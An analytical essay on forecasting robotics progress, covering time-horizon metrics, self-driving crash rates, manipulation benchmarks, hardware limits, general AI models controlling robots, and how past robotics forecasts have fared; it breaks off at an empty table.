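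Robotaxi crashes do not depend on an owner's decision to intervene. Salkunrakentaja's *Teslan robottitaksit kolhivat neljä kertaa ihmiskuskeja useammin* (2026) cites an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis up to mid-January, with a safety monitor on board for nearly all of those miles. Motorhead counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million fully driverless miles through September, or about one per 83,000 miles. Because there were so few crashes, the 95% intervals overlap widely, with roughly 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash for the first estimate and 56,000 to 130,000 for the second. These numbers can't establish an improvement, and the two rates were also measured under different conditions because the monitors had been removed.

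At 30 miles per hour, one crash per 83,000 miles corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 1,900 hours. The critical disengagements in private Teslas gave a horizon of 34 hours. Most of the difference comes from the definition of failure, so readers need that definition to interpret a driving horizon.

Waymo's record shows that progress in driving depends heavily on the approach. By February 2026 Waymo had driven more than 127 million miles with no driver or safety monitor, and Salkunrakentaja reports that it crashed less often than the average human. By then, Tesla's customers had driven 8 billion supervised miles with FSD. Waymo restricts its cars to mapped areas and uses both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. A forecast of when driverless taxis would arrive, based on Tesla's trend, would have been years too late for the cities Waymo serves.

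Roth estimates that Waymo removed its safety drivers when its cars averaged about 30,000 city miles between disengagements. He converts this to 48,000 miles on all roads, 25 times the figure for Tesla's version 14. Extrapolating Tesla's trend, he expects it to reach that level around 2031, with a range of 2030 to 2033. That range looks too narrow, because he reports that the prediction interval spans about two orders of magnitude by 2032, and a factor of ten in either direction shifts the date by more than three years at his growth rate. With METR's 20-month doubling time, the same calculation gives 2034.

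### Robot arms and a cup of coffee

RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, was the only manipulation benchmark in METR's comparison. METR used the length of the recorded demonstrations for 18 tasks as the human times and took the robots' success rates from a public leaderboard. METR's summary and conclusions cover driving and computer use but not RLBench.

The estimate is weak for several reasons. RLBench demonstrations are movements of a simulated arm, so their length depends on the arm's speed and may differ greatly from the time a person would need by hand. The tasks also last only about 5 to 20 seconds, a narrow range for detecting any effect of length. Finally, METR still wants task-by-task results for RLBench so that it can test how strongly length and difficulty are related.

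The estimated horizon depends heavily on the assumed slope, β. Suppose all the tasks take ten seconds and a policy succeeds at 80% of them. Its horizon is 26 seconds with a β of 1, 50 seconds with a β of 0.6, and nearly 8 minutes with a β of 0.25. If the score rises to 95%, the horizon at a β of 0.6 increases to about 5 minutes, even though the policy has not been tested on anything longer than ten seconds. A benchmark approaching saturation can therefore produce a steep trend in horizons that is mostly extrapolation.

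No published study up to November 2026 appears to have measured time horizons for manipulation on real robots. The closest is an informal test of a language model directing a person. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, philh sent photographs of his flat to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and followed its instructions. A commenter counted three mistakes that would have required human help and guessed that an experienced person would need seven minutes to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Those figures imply one failure every 2.3 minutes and a 50% horizon of 1.6 minutes (95% interval: 33 seconds to 8 minutes).

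A METR (2026) article by one of the method's main authors cites this result as a real-world coffee-making horizon of about two minutes. The result measures only perception and planning, because a human hand did all the grasping and pouring. In later tests in other people's kitchens, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview made few mistakes, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reportedly failed badly. The author also gave the original model some unrequested help, so even 1.6 minutes may be an overestimate.

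An industrial robot's long run of successful repetitions doesn't show that it can do long tasks. At its 99.4% success rate, DYNA's napkin-folding robot has a 50% chance of folding about 115 napkins in a row without an error. If a person needs 20 seconds per napkin (an invented figure), that run represents 38 minutes of human work. But METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. By the same rule, the robot has shown high reliability on a 20-second task, and its horizon on longer tasks remains unknown.

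### From one minute to eight hours

Suppose, purely for illustration, that robots had a 50% horizon of one minute today. Reaching eight hours would take

log₂(480) ≈ 8.9 doublings.

Higher reliability requires more. At a constant failure rate, the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons is

ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69,

or another 6.1 doublings. The table shows how long three different targets would take.

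| Doubling time | Where it comes from | 8-hour tasks at 50% | 1-minute tasks at 99% | 8-hour tasks at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Software since 2023 | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years |
| 7 months | Software, 2019 to early 2025 | 5 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| 12 months | Roth's Tesla fit, rounded | 9 years | 6 years | 15 years |
| 20 months | METR's Tesla estimate | 15 years | 10 years | 25 years |

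The doubling time affects the forecast dates far more than the starting point does. If the horizon today were 10 seconds instead of a minute, the dates would be 10 months later at the fastest rate and a little over four years later at the slowest. Changing the doubling time from 4 to 20 months delays the first target by 12 years and the last by 20. Nobody has measured a doubling time for manipulation, so the forecast depends mostly on whether the forecaster believes robot arms will improve like software or like Tesla's cars.

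The required success rate also matters. A robot that folds laundry or loads a machine repeats short tasks, and its owner needs it to get nearly all of them right. For such work, a one-minute horizon at 99% may be more useful than an eight-hour horizon at 50%. If the owner needs 99.9%, reaching a one-minute horizon requires 9.4 doublings, slightly more than reaching eight hours at 50%.

The factor of 69 may also be too small. A constant failure rate implies that the 50% horizon is about 3 times as long as the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio of 4 to 6 for software. Epoch AI extends the logistic curve to 99% and gets a factor of roughly 100. With METR's average β of 0.6, the curve gives about 200, which would add two and a half years at the slowest rate in the table. Both factors are extrapolations, since METR says it can't fit a 99% horizon with its present data. Fitting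 one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored.

### Does a longer task mean a harder one for a robot?

A person can put a key in a lock within seconds but takes several minutes to cross a large building. For robots, the quicker task is often the harder one. Rivière and Denain, for instance, graded robots two levels lower on precise insertion than on transporting people inside buildings.

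The formula does not give a useful horizon when such tasks are fitted with one curve. Suppose a robot inserts the key in 60% of attempts at a task that takes a person 5 seconds, and crosses the building in 95% of attempts at one that takes 5 minutes (invented success rates). The fitted β is then −0.43, which means the curve predicts that the robot will do better as tasks get longer. The 50% point falls at 2.6 seconds, and the predicted success rate is above 50% for every longer task.

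METR encountered milder versions of this problem. The length of a video barely predicted whether models could answer questions about it, and the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if most models had a β below 0.25. METR suggests that horizons work best when longer tasks contain more steps, each of which can fail.

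Many manipulation tasks do have that structure. Setting a table involves more grasps than moving one plate. But precision can make a task harder without making it take a person much longer. The tighter holes in *The Curse of Precision* took far more data to master, but would probably take a person only slightly longer. The need for precision may also explain the short horizons for computer use. In a sample of failures from one benchmark, more than 75% included inaccurate mouse clicks, and a click takes a person about a second.

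Defenders of the metric can reply that software tasks of equal length also vary enormously in difficulty, and that the trend survives because the variation averages out over many tasks. That argument works if the mix of tasks stays fixed and length still predicts difficulty on average, but it would fail for a robot benchmark of short precise tasks and long easy ones. Separate curves for navigation, coarse handling and precise assembly would be safer, and each would need enough tasks to show whether its β is clearly above zero. Epoch AI also argues for separating fields, using the example of chess, where a similar analysis would have given computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days.

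Researchers would also have to decide how to time the humans, because a person works much faster by hand than when teleoperating a robot. If teleoperation took, hypothetically, five times as long, using it as the baseline would make every horizon five times longer but leave the doubling time unchanged, provided the ratio stayed constant. Kwa and colleagues found a comparable effect in software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. Timing people working by hand is better for predicting when robots could replace human work, while a teleoperated baseline like RoboDojo's is better for judging the policy alone.

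### Measuring without human times

For continuous work such as driving or sorting parcels, the average time between interventions is a simpler measure. It requires no human timings and no assumption about β, and METR considers it a valid measure in its own right for self-driving.

Measuring time between interventions favors slower robots. A robot that folds napkins at half the speed, with the same error rate per napkin, will go twice as long between errors. Counting interventions per thousand items avoids this, as does dividing the number of interventions by the time a person would need for the same work. Neither measure includes the robot's speed, so it has to be reported separately.

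The count must also include remote help. Motorhead found five reports of crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, and in four the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes such a case. A robot company that counted only technician visits would miss every rescue by a teleoperator. Even a complete count is imprecise when failures are rare. With ten interventions, the true rate is uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction.

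For precise work, researchers could replace time with tolerance and report the smallest clearance at which a robot succeeds in 50% or 99% of attempts. This would capture difficulty that human time does not reflect, and repeating the test each year with the same pegs and holes would give a trend in millimetres. For long household tasks, the time horizon would still be useful once the tolerances and materials were fixed. A first study could time people on perhaps a hundred such tasks, lasting from seconds to an hour, and run the same policies on all of them to test whether β is large enough for a horizon to be meaningful.

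## When trends from software carry over to physical tasks

Progress in robotics is more likely to resemble progress in software when developers can use compute to generate training experience, success is easy to check, failures are reversible, hardware and sensing do not limit performance, and gains in general AI models carry over to the task. Physical tasks vary widely in how many of these conditions they meet.

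### Moravec's paradox

In the late 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and other computer scientists noted that computers did well on tests of intelligence but failed at things people find easy. This is Moravec's paradox. Fortune (2025) reports that humanoid robots can now do backflips but often struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water. Posa writes in *Physical Learning for Robotics* (2025) that robots lack even a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between abstract AI and physical skill is widening.

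One explanation is that human ancestors had to move and handle objects every day but almost never had to do calculus, so the brain evolved to be extremely good at movement and people underestimate how hard it is. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) also points to a lack of training data. People can't put their physical skills into words, so the web contains little that would teach a robot to scrub a pan.

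The company's own test supports the second explanation. Its pretrained robot model, fine-tuned on a set of household challenges, succeeded in 52% of attempts and completed 72% of the task on average. A standard vision-language model, fine-tuned without the robot pretraining, never succeeded and completed 9% on average. Robot data made a large difference, but the test can't show whether more of it would close the remaining gap. The paradox should weaken as recordings accumulate if data is the main obstacle, but physical skills could lag for much longer if evolution's methods are hard to match.

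### Experience that compute can buy

A computer can run thousands of copies of a programming problem at once, so a developer with twice as many chips can give a coding model roughly twice as much practice. Robots can practice this way only where simulation is close enough to reality, which is more often true of walking than of handling objects.

Robot training can fail even in a simulator, where experience is easy to generate. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave general AI models a graphics chip and four hours to train controllers for simulated legged robots. The models designed the scoring rules and training schedules themselves. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the most competent controllers, but no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor. The test allowed only small networks and at most 32 simulated copies at a time, so raising these limits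 might have produced better results.

Simulation can speed up progress even if it replaces only some real practice. It already replaces much of the real data needed to teach a robot to open a drawer, so this condition is partly met for some manipulation tasks. Better simulators would extend it to others.

### Checking success and undoing failure

Telling a 98% success rate from 99% takes about 2,300 rollouts per policy. At 83 seconds each, the time Hugging Face's operators needed per shirt, those rollouts would take one robot 53 hours. A computer can run 2,300 short software tests in parallel within minutes. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that tests on real robots also require resetting, which language benchmarks do not.

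Checking a robot's work is much easier in some workplaces than in others. In a warehouse, weighing a container or scanning a barcode can confirm that a robot picked the right item. Deciding whether a pan is clean or a bed is tidy takes more judgement.

Reversible failures matter because much of the recent improvement in general models comes from learning between attempts. When Berman and colleagues had models balance a pendulum or keep a ball in the air with flippers, most newer models did little better than older ones on the first try. The newer models' advantage grew on later tries, after they had seen what went wrong. The simulator let them start over each time, just as a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file.

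A robot has fewer chances to start over when cooking than a coding agent has when writing software. Rivière and Denain note that cooking is particularly hard because its timing makes errors unrecoverable. But many manipulation errors are minor. In one demonstration they describe, a robot putting earphones into a charging case corrected the ones it had misaligned. A robot that can retry a missed grasp is in a similar position to a coding agent, as long as it detects the miss and has not broken anything.

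### Can robots learn dexterity without touch?

The strongest argument that hardware will hold robots back is Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks, whose companies developed the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, argues that developers are training robots on the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and video doesn't record anything they sense.

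Brooks also disputes the analogy with earlier successes in machine learning. In speech recognition, he says, engineers first divided the signal into frequency bands rather than starting with raw sound, using methods that telephone networks had developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image recognition and language models also relied on carefully prepared inputs. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and replaying touch, so developers don't yet know what inputs to give a learning system.

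His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. The videos show how much touch helps, but she still lit the match. She could also still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and most robots have no equivalent senses.

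The best counter-evidence comes from challenges that Brooks cited as examples of human dexterity. His colleague Benjie Holson designed 15 of them and expected the hardest to take a year or more. According to Scientific American, Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months, using cameras and no force sensors. Holson explains that a camera on the robot's wrist can show the rubber fingers and the object deforming, which lets the policy infer force. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera can show the knife pressing into the bread.

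These results show that such tasks are possible without touch, but not whether vision can make robots reliable. The robot still failed about half the time, although the company says it could have done more to raise the success rate. Holson adds that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Rivière and Denain found no evidence that the key-turning skill transferred to other locks. The robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those particular locks. Cameras also can't detect everything a hand can feel, and Holson says nobody yet knows how a robot would find keys in a pocket.

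Developers could also start recording touch. Brooks describes a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a touch-sensing robot hand to a person's glove, so that the recordings include contact as well as movement. If such devices became cheap and durable, his objection would apply only to current training methods. Brooks has a commercial interest in the debate, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and he says investors have asked why it isn't building humanoids.

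### Hands, control speed, batteries and price

Grippers with two parallel fingers date from the mid-1960s and are still the most common robot hands. Brooks says nobody has built jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. A gripper's shape can make a task impossible. Physical Intelligence's robot could not turn a shirtsleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside, and it could not peel an orange without a tool. More training would not have helped with either task, but a redesigned gripper might solve the sleeve problem at once.

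Control speed is a problem mainly for robots that have to balance. Berman and colleagues estimate that directly controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 decisions a second. Without extended reasoning, the general models they tested made 0.2 to 0.4 a second, 200 to 400 times too slow. They therefore paused the simulator while the models chose each movement. They did not pause it for manipulation, because an arm bolted to a table can stay still between instructions. Another solution is to let a small, fast policy control the joints while a general model makes the less frequent decisions.

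Battery life varies with the type of robot. Rivière and Denain report about two hours for the best four-legged robots and 10 to 20 hours for wheeled ones. Long-endurance drones and underwater robots also last about two hours. That can be enough for commercial use, since one underwater robot with a two-hour battery inspects pipes and cables for paying customers. A warehouse arm can plug into the wall.

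Robot prices may fall much more slowly than the price of computing. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks as saying that machines that lift real loads can't shrink as chips did, and that smaller designs might at best cut prices fourfold, which is only two halvings. However, current prices already differ by more than that. Rivière and Denain list humanoids at $13,500 and $130,000, though the two machines are not equivalent. Cheaper designs and mass production could therefore matter more than the physical limit Brooks describes.

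### Do better general models produce better robots?

In *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (Foundation for American Innovation, August 2026), Amelia Michael argues that robotics is only weakly coupled to progress in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Robot policies often use a small vision-language model to interpret instructions and recognise objects. Once that model can reliably find the cup on the table, better language skills do little to help the arm grasp it, so robotics companies have to improve their policies mainly with their own data.

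*VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more capable vision-language models make better robot policies. The researchers turned 24 models, some with extra training, into policies by the same simple method and compared them on three simulated benchmarks. Starting from a pretrained model consistently helped, but the model's general abilities poorly predicted how well the resulting policy worked. Kosmos-2, an older model, beat the much newer Qwen2.5-VL in some environments. Extra training in skills such as pointing and judging depth did not reliably improve the policies.

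The main weakness was in the part of the model that processes images. Training that part to represent information useful for movement consistently improved results, even when the team left it unchanged during later robot training. Most of the models had no more than 10 billion parameters, so the study can't rule out gains from much larger ones. *ScaleVLA* argues that developers should make fuller use of those larger models. A general model can also lose some of its ability when developers convert it into a policy. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several policies on 50 simulated tasks and warns that training on robot actions can erode the original model's reasoning.

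Michael nevertheless thinks future frontier models could suddenly improve robot capabilities. They might control robots directly or by instructing faster policies. They might also build simulators that reproduce friction and contact accurately enough for policies to work on real robots without further training, infer the missing movements and forces from existing video, or invent training methods that need much less data. Any of these could avoid the slow collection of demonstrations, so a scaling law fitted to current methods could badly underestimate later progress.

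Michael doesn't think such a jump is certain. Robots may need information that no existing video or simulator contains, in which case people would still have to collect it. Coding agents have been very useful in related fields but haven't dramatically accelerated robotics, which she considers possible evidence that real-world data is the obstacle. She also says current methods might produce human-level robots first, which would make help from frontier models largely irrelevant.

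### Direct tests of general models on robots

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether Claude, a general model, could help people program an unfamiliar robot. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees without robotics expertise were randomly split into two teams and spent a day trying to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. Because the experiment compared only two teams, differences between the people could explain some of the result.

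Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working almost alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

| Who did the programming | Total time |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
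| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | under 10 minutes |

In 2025, Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie and colleagues attribute the improvement since then to general improvements in the model, because Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its robotics skills. This is good evidence that general models can quickly take over the software work around a robot. It is much weaker evidence about physical skill, since the tasks did not require the model to create a low-level movement controller. Opus 4.7 could position the robot behind the ball but could not control it well enough to bring the ball back.

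Berman and colleagues tested physical control more directly. When general models moved a simulated arm themselves, the best one completed 5.5% of 200 attempts at kitchen tasks and several completed none. On a smaller set of tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could use a simple tool to mark a point on the camera image and read off the object and distance there. A better connection to the robot can therefore make the same model look far more capable, even if its underlying abilities have not changed.

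The models also struggled with basic spatial reasoning. None could guide a real robot dog around an office corridor. One, Grok 4.1 Fast, saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door until the testers stopped it.

More recent results from simulation suggest faster progress. GPT-6 Astra's score on the October 2026 RoboDojo leaderboard was about 25 times GPT-5.5's, though it still did poorly on precision tasks. This gain came two months after Michael's essay and fits her suggestion that general models might themselves control robots. At least in simulation, it also weakens her observation that new model releases seldom have much effect on robotics.

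### The five conditions applied to three kinds of work

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Condition | Navigation | Warehouse picking | Household manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute can buy experience | Mostly met: simulated training transfers fairly reliably | Partly met: boxes are easier to simulate than soft bags | Weak for cloth, liquids and food; better for drawers |
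| Success is cheap to check | Mostly met: sensors can record position and collisions | Mostly met: scales and scanners can confirm a pick | Often unmet: many results need judgement |
| Failures are reversible | Often at walking speed, but not in a serious traffic crash | Usually: the robot can retry or ask for help | Mixed: a robot can repeat a grasp but not unburn food |
| Hardware and sensing suffice | Mostly met, within battery limits | Met for items that suit the gripper | Uncertain: grippers are crude and touch is usually missing |
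| General models help | Partly: they write useful programs but lose track of position | Little evidence; purpose-built systems already work well | Partly: they can plan and supervise, but direct control is unreliable |

The ratings fit the pattern of commercial use, in which navigation and warehouse picking are well ahead of household work, but they do not predict a growth rate. Navigation has the best ratings, yet estimates of the doubling time for Tesla's driving horizon ranged from about 12 to 20 months, much longer than the recent doubling time for software. A single unmet condition can also prevent progress on a task, as with the gripper that could not fit inside a sleeve.

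Engineers can sometimes change the work so that it meets more of the conditions. Brooks says packaging and suction grippers have developed together, so robots can pick up soft parcels more easily. This makes warehouses easier to automate even if the robot's policy stays the same. Engineers have fewer chances to do this in homes because homes change constantly. Rivière and Denain point out that owners won't want to retrain a robot whenever they buy new pans.

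### Forecasting from a score near zero

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation often works well for predicting the rate of progress on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but badly for tasks it can't do at all, such as those in robotics. A 2016 list of important AI capabilities left out programming and question answering, so extending the trends on that list would have missed much of what language models later did.

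When success rates are near zero, forecasts depend heavily on the curve used to extend them. Suppose a robot succeeds at 1% of a set of tasks one year and 2% the next. A straight line reaches 50% after another 48 years, a logistic curve after about five and a half, and yearly doubling in less than five. If each score came from 200 rollouts, the trend would be based on only two successes in the first year and four in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

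Erdil instead starts with the human brain, which proves that the task is possible. He estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so learning takes at most about 10²⁴ operations. He infers from the size of the human genome that the learning algorithm must take up much less than 100 megabytes. He argues that developers already have enough compute and data for most tasks but lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

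Robotics roughly meets the first two requirements on paper. Epoch AI's trend line for manipulation models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by August 2025, although this includes the training of language models. A person awake for 16 hours a day accumulates about 175,000 hours of experience in 30 years, and Generalist has recorded more than 500,000 hours. But those recordings are not equivalent to one person's lifetime of experience, because a policy trained on them learns only from what other people did, whereas a child feels each contact and can try again to see what changes.

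Erdil's approach doesn't imply that robots will improve soon, either. He expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has more data than people do and its algorithms are not as far behind theirs. Evolution gave people very efficient algorithms for movement and perception, so physical tasks could come late. His argument is a good reason to distrust century-long forecasts based on scores near zero. It is weaker for folding laundry, which robots can already do fairly well, than for assembling furniture or cooking a complete meal.

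### Slower progress and sudden jumps

The reasons for slower progress mostly affect the growth rate. Holson says each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data, turning days of collection into weeks or months. Tests also take longer as robots become more reliable, and durable hands may improve only gradually. If the work required grows faster than budgets, the doubling time will lengthen.

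A jump would instead raise performance abruptly, perhaps because a new simulator handled contact well or a general model learned to supervise robot policies reliably. The old growth rate might then resume from a higher level. Forecasters can't treat these two possibilities as errors that cancel out. Suppose robots start with a one-minute time horizon and need 8.9 doublings to reach eight hours:

| Scenario | Years to an eight-hour horizon |
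|---|---|
| The horizon doubles every 12 months | 8.9 |
| The doubling time is 20 months instead | 14.8 |
| The horizon doubles every 12 months, plus one 16-fold jump along the way | 4.9 |

The average of the slow and jump scenarios is 9.9 years, close to the original trend, although neither scenario comes within three years of that date. Reporting only the average would seem to confirm the trend and would hide the disagreement about what drives progress.

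A jump could also be followed by a slowdown. All of Michael's routes improve the software, and none would make a gripper narrower or a battery last longer. If better software suddenly made current robots much more capable, further progress might depend on how quickly manufacturers could improve the hardware.

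## Dated forecasts and how they have fared

Some robotics forecasts are now old enough to check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, conducted in May and June 2016, about 32 milestones. Three of the milestones required a robot body, and about 30 of them judged each of those three.

### What AI researchers expected

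The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that it would be feasible for a robot to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee" within 5.6 years, or by about the start of 2022. It gave the same chance to building any LEGO set from its instructions with non-specialised hardware by the autumn of 2024, and to a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets by early 2028.

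No such robot existed by the date forecast for laundry. By 2026 the start-up Sunday was claiming 99% success in unfamiliar homes, but robots were typically still several times slower than people.

The LEGO forecast was probably wrong too. Nvidia's GR00T 2 can assemble toys from scattered parts, but "any LEGO set" covers far more parts and designs, and by February 2026 robots had demonstrated only some steps of furniture assembly. Some robots can already outrun the fastest human sprinter, so one could win the 5 km race before 2028, and may already be able to. If so, the researchers expected manipulation to improve faster than it has, and underestimated progress in running.

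Three milestones are too few to establish that, because a single 50% forecast can't be right or wrong by itself. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If forecasters are well calibrated, about half their milestones should arrive by the 50% date. If the laundry and LEGO outcomes were independent, such forecasters would miss both a quarter of the time.

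The word "feasible" makes scoring harder still. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a later survey, defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. A successful robot would prove that a task is feasible, but the lack of one proves little because those laboratories may not have tried.

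That later survey, in the autumn of 2023, collected about 250 estimates per task from a pool of 2,778 researchers. The researchers put all three robot milestones within ten years, and wiring a new house 17 years away, in about 2040. The date forecast earlier for laundry had already passed, and a much larger group again expected success within a decade. Between a 2022 survey and this one, as ChatGPT became famous, the typical forecast for the race came about 3.5 years closer, but the forecasts for laundry and LEGO hardly changed.

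Survey medians also depend on how the organisers word the questions and combine the answers. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task. Respondents who named a year for a 50% chance gave a combined answer of 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining the curves both involve judgement. In the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but the survey sampled authors at general AI venues, who may know little about robots.

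### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks published dated predictions, without probabilities, on 1 January 2018 and scores them himself every year. Most of them take the form "no earlier than" a given year, and a few also have a "by" year (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*).

Brooks's robot predictions have held up well. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a vehicle to inside a front door before 2025, or a robot that could get around almost any US home, including its steps and clutter, before 2026. He reports that neither has happened yet. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he also counted two of his 2028 predictions as correct in mid-2026, 18 months early. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would be delivering parcels in this way, or helping elderly people with several physical tasks such as washing and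 getting out of bed.

However, a "no earlier than" prediction can only fail if something happens too soon. The elder-care prediction would be just as correct if such robots took until 2060. Someone who had written "not before 2028" beside each of these household and delivery tasks would have done as well as Brooks, without knowing anything about robots. Brooks says his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots on sale are "in real danger", meaning he was too optimistic, but a delay can't make them wrong by the rules of his scorecard.

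Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and no later than 2040, so he could be wrong if they arrive either before or after that period. In January 2026 he saw much better suction grippers but very slow progress on jointed hands. The prediction still needs a definition of "dexterous", since a company could sell a five-fingered hand tomorrow and buyers could disagree about whether it qualified.

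Whether a forecast about driverless taxis has failed can depend on how "driverless" is defined. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points would operate in a major US city before 2032. Waymo now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, but Brooks does not consider its cars fully driverless because remote staff can give them instructions and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. A scorer who accepts remote help could already mark the prediction wrong, while Brooks leaves it open. He does accept remote help for a separate prediction, that such taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to serve ten in 2026. If it meets that plan, it would still have to grow from ten cities to 50 in 2027 for this prediction to fail.

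Brooks's newest robot prediction, made in March 2025, is that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He adds that dexterity could improve markedly in that time and still be pathetic. The prediction may be impossible to score because it doesn't list tasks or a required success rate, so supporters and critics could both claim to have been right about the same robot in 2036.

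### Capability misses and deployment misses

The table separates capability forecasts from deployment forecasts. A capability forecast fails if no robot can do the task. A deployment forecast can also fail because the robot is too expensive, too few factories make it, or nobody wants it.

| Forecast | Made by | Date given | Standing in November 2026 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | AI researchers, 2016 | 50% by early 2022 | Missed, with speed the clearest gap | Capability |
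| Build any LEGO set from instructions | AI researchers, 2016 | 50% by autumn 2024 | Probably missed | Capability |
| Win a 5 km city race on two legs | AI researchers, 2016 | 50% by early 2028 | Not yet due, possibly feasible already | Capability |
| Wire a new house | AI researchers, 2023 | 50% by about 2040 | Not yet due | Capability |
| Get around almost any US home, in a laboratory demonstration | Brooks, 2018 | Not before 2026 | Correct, by his own scoring | Capability |
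| Deliver parcels inside the front door, in regular use | Brooks, 2018 | Not before 2028 | Called correct early | Deployment |
| Give elderly people several kinds of physical help | Brooks, 2018 | Not before 2028 | Called correct early | Deployment |
| Dexterous hands generally available | Brooks, 2018 | Between 2030 and 2040 | Not yet due | Deployment |
| Humanoids in 10% of US households | Head of a humanoid company, by January 2026 | By 2030 | Not yet due, and very unlikely | Deployment |

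The laundry and LEGO misses are about capability, since survey respondents were told to ignore whether anyone would choose to build the robot. The parcel delivery and elder care forecasts are about deployment, but they are nowhere near being tested because robots also lack the capability. The household target would probably be missed even if humanoids learned to do all the housework tomorrow, because factories could not build enough of them in time.

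Newer questions could be easier to score. In April 2026 Epoch AI released a set of robotics questions with Metaculus, a forecasting platform, to accompany *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). They are too recent to have much of a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* concerns software, but its format would suit robots because it specifies a task length, success rate and benchmark. Respondents forecast when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

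Forecasters could predict whether, by a given date, a robot will fold 100 mixed garments in an unfamiliar home with at most one failure, taking no more than twice as long as a person. An independent tester would choose the garments and the home. If failures were independent of one another, a robot with a true success rate of 99% per garment would have at most one failure about 74% of the time, and a robot with a rate of 95% only about 4% of the time.

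### A worked forecast

Suppose that a policy succeeds in 70% of rollouts today and a buyer wants 99%. Sartor and Thompson's average scaling exponents imply that the policy needs about 6,300 times as much data under familiar conditions and 3.4 billion times as much under unfamiliar ones. If useful data grows by a factor of g each year, a data multiple of M takes

T = log M / log g

years. With tenfold growth, chosen purely for illustration, the answers are 3.8 and 9.5 years, which means the autumn of 2030 and the spring of 2036. The data requirements differ by a factor of more than 500,000, but the dates are less than six years apart because exponential growth covers each further factor of ten in one more year.

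The table varies the growth rate and adds an error floor of 0.5%.

| Yearly growth in useful data | Familiar conditions, no floor | Familiar conditions, 0.5% floor | Unfamiliar conditions, no floor | Unfamiliar conditions, 0.5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
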